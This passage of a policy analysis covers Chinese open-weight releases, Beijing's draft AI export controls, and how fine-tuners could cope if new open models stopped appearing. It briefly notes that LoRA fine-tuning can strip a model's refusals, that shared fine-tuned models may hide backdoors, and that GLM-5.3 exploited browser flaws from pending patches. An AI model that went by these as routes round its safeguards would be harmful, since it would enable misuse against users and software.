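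Chinese companies also had trouble selling hosted models abroad. Zhipu, now Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service. Customers who won't send their data to a Chinese company may still run its model themselves.

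If necessity explains most of the openness, companies with plenty of chips and customers should publish less, and to some extent they do. ByteDance has kept Doubao closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, sold Qwen 3 Max and the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as hosted services. Webster thinks the Qwen 3.6 decision was most likely commercial. But Alibaba went back to publishing its top model with Qwen 3.8, so it isn't steadily becoming more closed.

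The claim about weak foreign sales is also becoming outdated. Asia Society found in the summer of 2026 that Chinese customers paid little for text models and that foreign demand had become the labs' main source of growth. Publishing their weights may have won the labs the trust that Zhipu lacked. If so, they would need open weights less than before, but they would have more to lose if Beijing cut them off from foreign customers.

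Open release in China looks more like a business practice the state encouraged than a plan it directed. ByteDance and Alibaba were both able to keep their best models closed despite years of official support for openness. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes many kinds of developers with different commercial strategies and doubts that all of those strategies will last. Foreign fine-tuners could therefore lose their supply of open models through a government order, or gradually, as each company finds that selling access pays better.

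### New licences for the largest models

Several Chinese companies still release open models but have started to charge for some commercial use. Moonshot's licence for K3 (quoted in Willison 2026) covers businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The clause also covers derivatives, so a hosting company can't avoid it by fine-tuning K3 first. Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

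Alibaba set a threshold of $50 million in revenue for its Max model, according to Forkast. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, went further with M2.7, which remains free only for personal, non-profit and research uses, according to BestHub, a technology site.

These terms don't restrict most hobbyists. A graduate student can still adapt M2.7 for research, and a small company can adapt K3 and sell a product based on it. But few people own enough hardware to run K3, so most will use a hosting company and indirectly pay whatever Moonshot charges the host. Seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter the day its weights were released, which suggests that hosts find the terms acceptable.

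### The meetings of June and July 2026

The Chinese government began to discuss limits that summer. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), an early July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites three anonymous people familiar with meetings over the previous month. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and attendees included officials from the state planning agency and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

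Chinese officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two sources said this covered open models as well as closed ones. One said officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who could invest in AI start-ups. Officials had not settled the scope or timing, and the limits might have applied only to future models.

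The sources said Chinese authorities were motivated partly by fear that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese systems. Officials may therefore have wanted to stop giving useful technology to a rival that was withholding its own best models.

Legal scholars had already suggested how limits might work. At a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle not publish the most sensitive technology. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in software.

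Chinese companies still released their models. Moonshot released K3's weights in late July, less than three weeks after the Reuters report. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and Huang's rule would probably have stopped its release, but the company released it in August.

### The October draft

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until November 15 and, effective immediately, required companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. By early December there was no sign of a final list.

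*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gave three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the second threshold. The top-ten threshold would not need updating as models improve, but officials would have to choose which tests determine the ranking.

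The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users. This table combines the post with the commerce ministry's explanation in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026):

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted service, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
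| Installing the model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Ordinary export licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

A Chinese company could therefore publish a model worldwide more easily than it could install a private copy for a bank in Jakarta. The withdrawn American rule of January 2025 also favoured published weights. Beijing's version is much more lenient than Chen's proposal, which would have required a security assessment for frontier models.

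The draft is stricter about data and hacking. It would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category. It would also ban technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 was available for download at the time. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far below the size limit, so a successor would probably escape the size rules but might fall under the hacking rules. That would depend largely on whether officials treated a general model that can write malicious code as a banned technology or as an ordinary model that can be misused.

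DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new registration within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian, and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the approval at first changed little for them. But the government now has a procedure it could apply to every major release. The licence is currently automatic, and officials could change that without writing a new law.

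### What an American project would face

As long as China keeps publishing open weights, an American ban on domestic ones would mostly change who supplies them. Chinese open models are already ahead of American ones, as Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) found. American fine-tuners would have to use Chinese base models or, if Washington banned those too, do without. Developers in Brazil or Indonesia would keep using Qwen.

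A ban would also give Beijing more reason to keep publishing open models. Webster says the benefits China gets from them include goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services and pressure on American companies' prices. China would gain more goodwill and more cloud customers if it became the only major supplier. If an American project needed a long lead, Washington would therefore want Beijing to close its models at the same time, which would probably require an agreement.

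Beijing might also stop the release of open models for its own reasons. Webster thinks officials would be more likely to change their minds after a serious cyber threat to China, or a demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon. Even then, they might require safeguards or have dangerous material removed from the training data instead of banning publication. He doubts that fear of dissidents would be the cause, since the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise.

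Chinese officials may also think they have time to wait. Several Chinese experts told Webster that any extraordinary danger would probably appear first in American models, which are more advanced, leaving Beijing time to stop a similar open release. That would work only if the Americans' problems became public. If a classified project discovered that its model could design a pathogen and told nobody, a Chinese lab might release a model with the same ability a few months later without knowing it. A secret project would need some way to warn Beijing, even though the warning would reveal what the project could do.

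If both governments closed their frontier models, the open-weight ecosystem would lose its main sources of new base models. The project's lead would be much safer, at least until someone else began releasing such models.

### Could other countries fill the gap?

Developers elsewhere also publish weights. France's Mistral released a model with 675 billion parameters in December 2025. Swiss universities trained a smaller model, Apertus, and published its weights, training data and code. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon models, and South Korea is paying several companies to build national models. None of these has recently been the world's strongest open model, but fine-tuners who need a competent assistant for ordinary office work could manage with them.

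Some of these efforts depend on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, as Cheung and Wang note. An Abu Dhabi university built its K2 Think model on Qwen in 2025, though it has since trained its own base model. South Korea evidently wanted independence. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, from its national programme, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Qwen.

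Money is probably not the main obstacle for a rich state. Any of these governments could afford the roughly $20 million that Arcee spent on its base model. Matching K3 would cost far more, and a government would have to keep paying because users soon switch to newer models. It would also have fewer strong models to distil if the American project withdrew its closed products and China stopped publishing models.

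Chips are a harder problem because Europe, the Gulf states and South Korea rely mainly on Nvidia for large training runs. An American project that bought most of Nvidia's output would leave them short, and Washington could also restrict exports to countries whose open models it considered dangerous. China has its own chip makers, though they can't yet make enough, so American pressure would work better on the countries that might replace China as a supplier of open models than on China itself.

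## What fine-tuners could do if new open models stopped coming

If Alibaba, Moonshot, Meta and the other large developers stopped publishing weights, and nobody in Europe, the Gulf or South Korea took their place, fine-tuners would still have Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and every other model they had already downloaded. To keep up, they would have to improve those models or train new base models themselves.

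So far, people have mostly adapted models released by large companies. Tan and colleagues compared monthly Hugging Face downloads in May 2025 and found 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B, which comes from a nonprofit institute.

### Low-rank adaptation

The usual cheap way to fine-tune a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. If both lists are 4,096 numbers long (the model's "width"), the matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, and full fine-tuning can change all of them.

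LoRA leaves this matrix, W, unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices, B and A. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. BA is as large as W, but training sets only the 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries of A and B, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

This saves a lot of memory, because a training program keeps several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. The correction for one matrix is about 260 kilobytes, so people can easily share it, though it does nothing without the base model. It is also limited in what changes it can make, because A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16 and B computes the whole correction from those 16.

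That is enough to change how a model behaves. LoRA works well for teaching a model a company's house style, getting it to sort complaints into fixed categories, or stopping it from refusing requests, because the base model already has the underlying ability. Adding large amounts of new knowledge is harder. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned substantially less but did less damage to the model's other abilities.

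### Composer 2 and its Kimi base

A company with more money can change all of a model's weights. Cursor did this to make its programming model, Composer 2, as the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. The company chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, as the base model after testing candidates for coding knowledge and considering how efficiently they would run.

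Cursor first continued the base model's pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, to teach it more about programming. It then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct, concise code as it attempted realistic tasks inside a copy of Cursor's product.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
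| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The improvement is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which closely resembles the training. It almost disappears on SWE-bench Multilingual if Moonshot's figure for the base model is right. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 on CursorBench, so Cursor had brought an open model close to the best closed ones in the one area its customers pay for.

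It is unclear how much Cursor spent. The training used chips in three regions, as well as clusters that could each run hundreds of thousands of virtual computers, so no hobbyist could have afforded it.

Another Cursor experiment suggests that a model's starting point affects how well it performs after reinforcement learning. Cursor gave copies of a small Qwen model three different amounts of the extra code training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code before the reinforcement learning, the higher its reward afterwards.

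A result from Cursor suggests that reinforcement learning can improve today's base models further, though it comes from one company's own tests. Some researchers think this training mainly teaches a model to pick more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, fine-tuners would soon run out of ways to improve a fixed set of base models. Cursor gave a model several attempts at each problem and counted a success if any of them worked. That score rose along with the average, so the training seems to have added new solutions.

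The gains can also be modest. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model for finance, law and other office work, which the company trained by reinforcement learning from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. By the company's own figures, it beat the base model by an average of 4.1 points across six tests. On an internal test, it outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost $0.13 a task, compared with $8.19 for Fable, but most of that performance at that price came from the base model.

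Cursor may not need open models for much longer. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, which reposts a July 2026 CNBC report, says SpaceX will buy the company for $60 billion, and SpaceX trains its own models. Smaller companies would have to find another supplier or hope to license the government project's models.

### Training over the internet

Volunteers could instead pool their chips to train a new base model. The main obstacle is communication, because chips in a data centre normally combine their results after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

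The solution is to let each site train alone for a while and then exchange a compressed summary of its changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the largest model yet trained from scratch this way. Each site trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes, compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The table applies the same formula to the other main from-scratch training runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which a model that guesses would score about 25.

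| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | – |

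Covenant-72B did slightly better on this exam than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6 after training on nearly twice as much text. That is a technical achievement, but Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years earlier.

The frontier is much further away. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. The gap to a typical closed model may be smaller. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post of December 5, reports Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, or about 200 times Covenant's total. A commenter replied that the largest, such as Fable, could have used more.

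Epoch AI found that the computing power used in distributed training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Distributed training also wastes some computing power, and the waste grows with the number of sites.

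Distributed methods are better suited to further training. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. It used more than 800 machines, mostly to generate practice answers, which they could do without constantly exchanging data. But the company started from an existing Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, and it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

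These networks are also less free of central control than their supporters suggest. Anyone could join the Covenant run, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and the updates passed through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. Pluralis used mostly consumer graphics cards, but a central gatekeeper admitted each machine, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). No participant in that system holds all the weights, and Avraham and colleagues want to make the weights impossible to extract so that the value stays with the contributors. Such a model would be a hosted service without a data centre, and fine-tuners couldn't download it.

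### Marin and its donated cluster

Marin, an independent project that began at Stanford University and uses a conventional cluster, has got further. It finished the main training of a 535-billion-parameter model on November 5, 2026, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). The model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the planned computation at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times Covenant's.

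The Marin project had ten full-time staff, up from one a year earlier (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Its 11 Nvidia racks held 792 chips, which provided roughly 1.5 million chip-hours over about eleven weeks. That is close to what Arcee used for the base model that cost it $20 million. An ecosystem cut off from new open models could therefore still produce large base models if somebody paid for them.

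Marin didn't have to pay for its computing because the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife donated it, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) by Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs the team. Open Athena says training on this scale is out of reach for most academic, nonprofit and even commercial labs. Marin also relies on other developers for data. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, lists 152 open datasets but notes that most of the text comes from a handful of open-source labs. If those labs closed, the existing data would remain but slowly go out of date.

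The training that turns a base model into a useful assistant is a bigger weakness. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other start-ups buy theirs privately. It puts Snowball, Marin's finished 67-billion-parameter model, nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size. The 535-billion-parameter model may do better, but Marin still has to give it this training.

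### Chips, hosts and copies

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights to fit in the chips' memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 18 chips. K3's actual download is slightly larger and would need 20. Users' conversations take up more memory.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | 80-gigabyte chips for the weights |
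|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball | 67 billion | 34 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 268 GB | 4 |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | 520 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

LoRA doesn't avoid this requirement, because the unchanged weights still have to be in memory. Full fine-tuning needs far more memory. A common setup keeps 16 bytes per parameter, which for K3 would fill 560 chips.

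Hobbyists are therefore limited to much smaller models. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits. A home computer can also run a model too large for its card, but slowly. One commenter on Slashdot ran Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with a 12-gigabyte card and got between 0.3 and 1.2 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take between 7 and 28 minutes. Several owners could also split a model between their computers. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, tested this with data-centre chips at three sites, on models of up to 75.8 billion parameters, but K3 is 37 times larger than that.

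Fine-tuners depend on hosting companies for the largest models, and Tan and colleagues note that there are few of them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that it was "ultimately impossible" to ban Chinese open models because the weights are freely available. He is right that copies would remain, but a small firm with K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights on its disks couldn't use them without a host willing to run the model. Chan told Scientific American that open release puts other companies' chips to work, but a government could stop much of that by regulating those companies.

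The storage that model-sharing sites provide is easier to replace. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, someone could send K3 in about two and a half days and a small LoRA file in seconds. Losing Hugging Face would still hurt, because people use it to find models, compare versions and check that a file comes from its stated developer. Without a trusted site, few users could tell whether a stranger's fine-tuned model contained a back door.

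To stop new open base models by buying up chips, a state would have to buy nearly every chip. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a government project could absorb all five labs and still leave enough for thousands of clusters the size of Marin's. It would also have little need for those small clusters. At the monthly rate that Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, one site could repeat Marin's entire computation about five times a day.

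Licensing would be cheaper than buying, because large data centres are hard to hide and, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out, belong to a few owners. The United States is especially well placed to do this, because 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone there, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But the licensing threshold would need to be low, because Marin's run used only about one thirty-seventh of the 10²⁶ operations set as the threshold in both the withdrawn American rule and the Chinese draft. Developers could also try to stay under the threshold by spreading a run across several sites.

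### How quickly the ecosystem would fall behind

By Hugging Face's estimate, the best open models would be two to five months behind closed ones when releases stopped. If nobody improved them, they would be 14 to 17 months behind a year later. New models from independent teams would be about as far behind. Adding Snowball's lag of 9 to 15 months to the present one gives 11 to 20 months, which is probably too low because it compares Snowball only with models of similar size.

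For the first year, fine-tuners would mostly keep adapting K3 and its contemporaries. After that, new models from teams like Marin would start to look better than those older models, but open models would probably keep falling further behind the frontier. If the computing power behind frontier models kept increasing fivefold a year and Marin's stayed the same, the gap would grow from 37-fold to more than 900-fold in two years. Independent teams would also have fewer new papers to learn from and no newer open models to distil. A general-purpose open model might be one to two years behind the frontier after the first year and more than two years behind after the second. These are rough guesses, and another large donation could change them.

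Specialized fine-tuners would stay competitive longer. Composer 2 shows that a well-funded company can nearly close the gap in one field, and for a while such a company could do the same with an old base model. But programmers can easily switch tools, so they would eventually move to one that solves harder problems.

Many other jobs don't get harder every year. Airbnb could keep summarising support calls with the Qwen model it has now, and a factory camera could keep spotting the same defects. Hospitals and law firms that want to keep documents on their own machines could update an old model with new text or let it search a current database. Researchers could still study how models work, though their findings would apply less and less to the models most people use.

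Attackers would also keep the models they already have. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Mozilla will keep publishing fixes, so this method would keep working with the same model for years after the last open release. Getting updates to users faster would do more to stop these attacks than cutting off new models.
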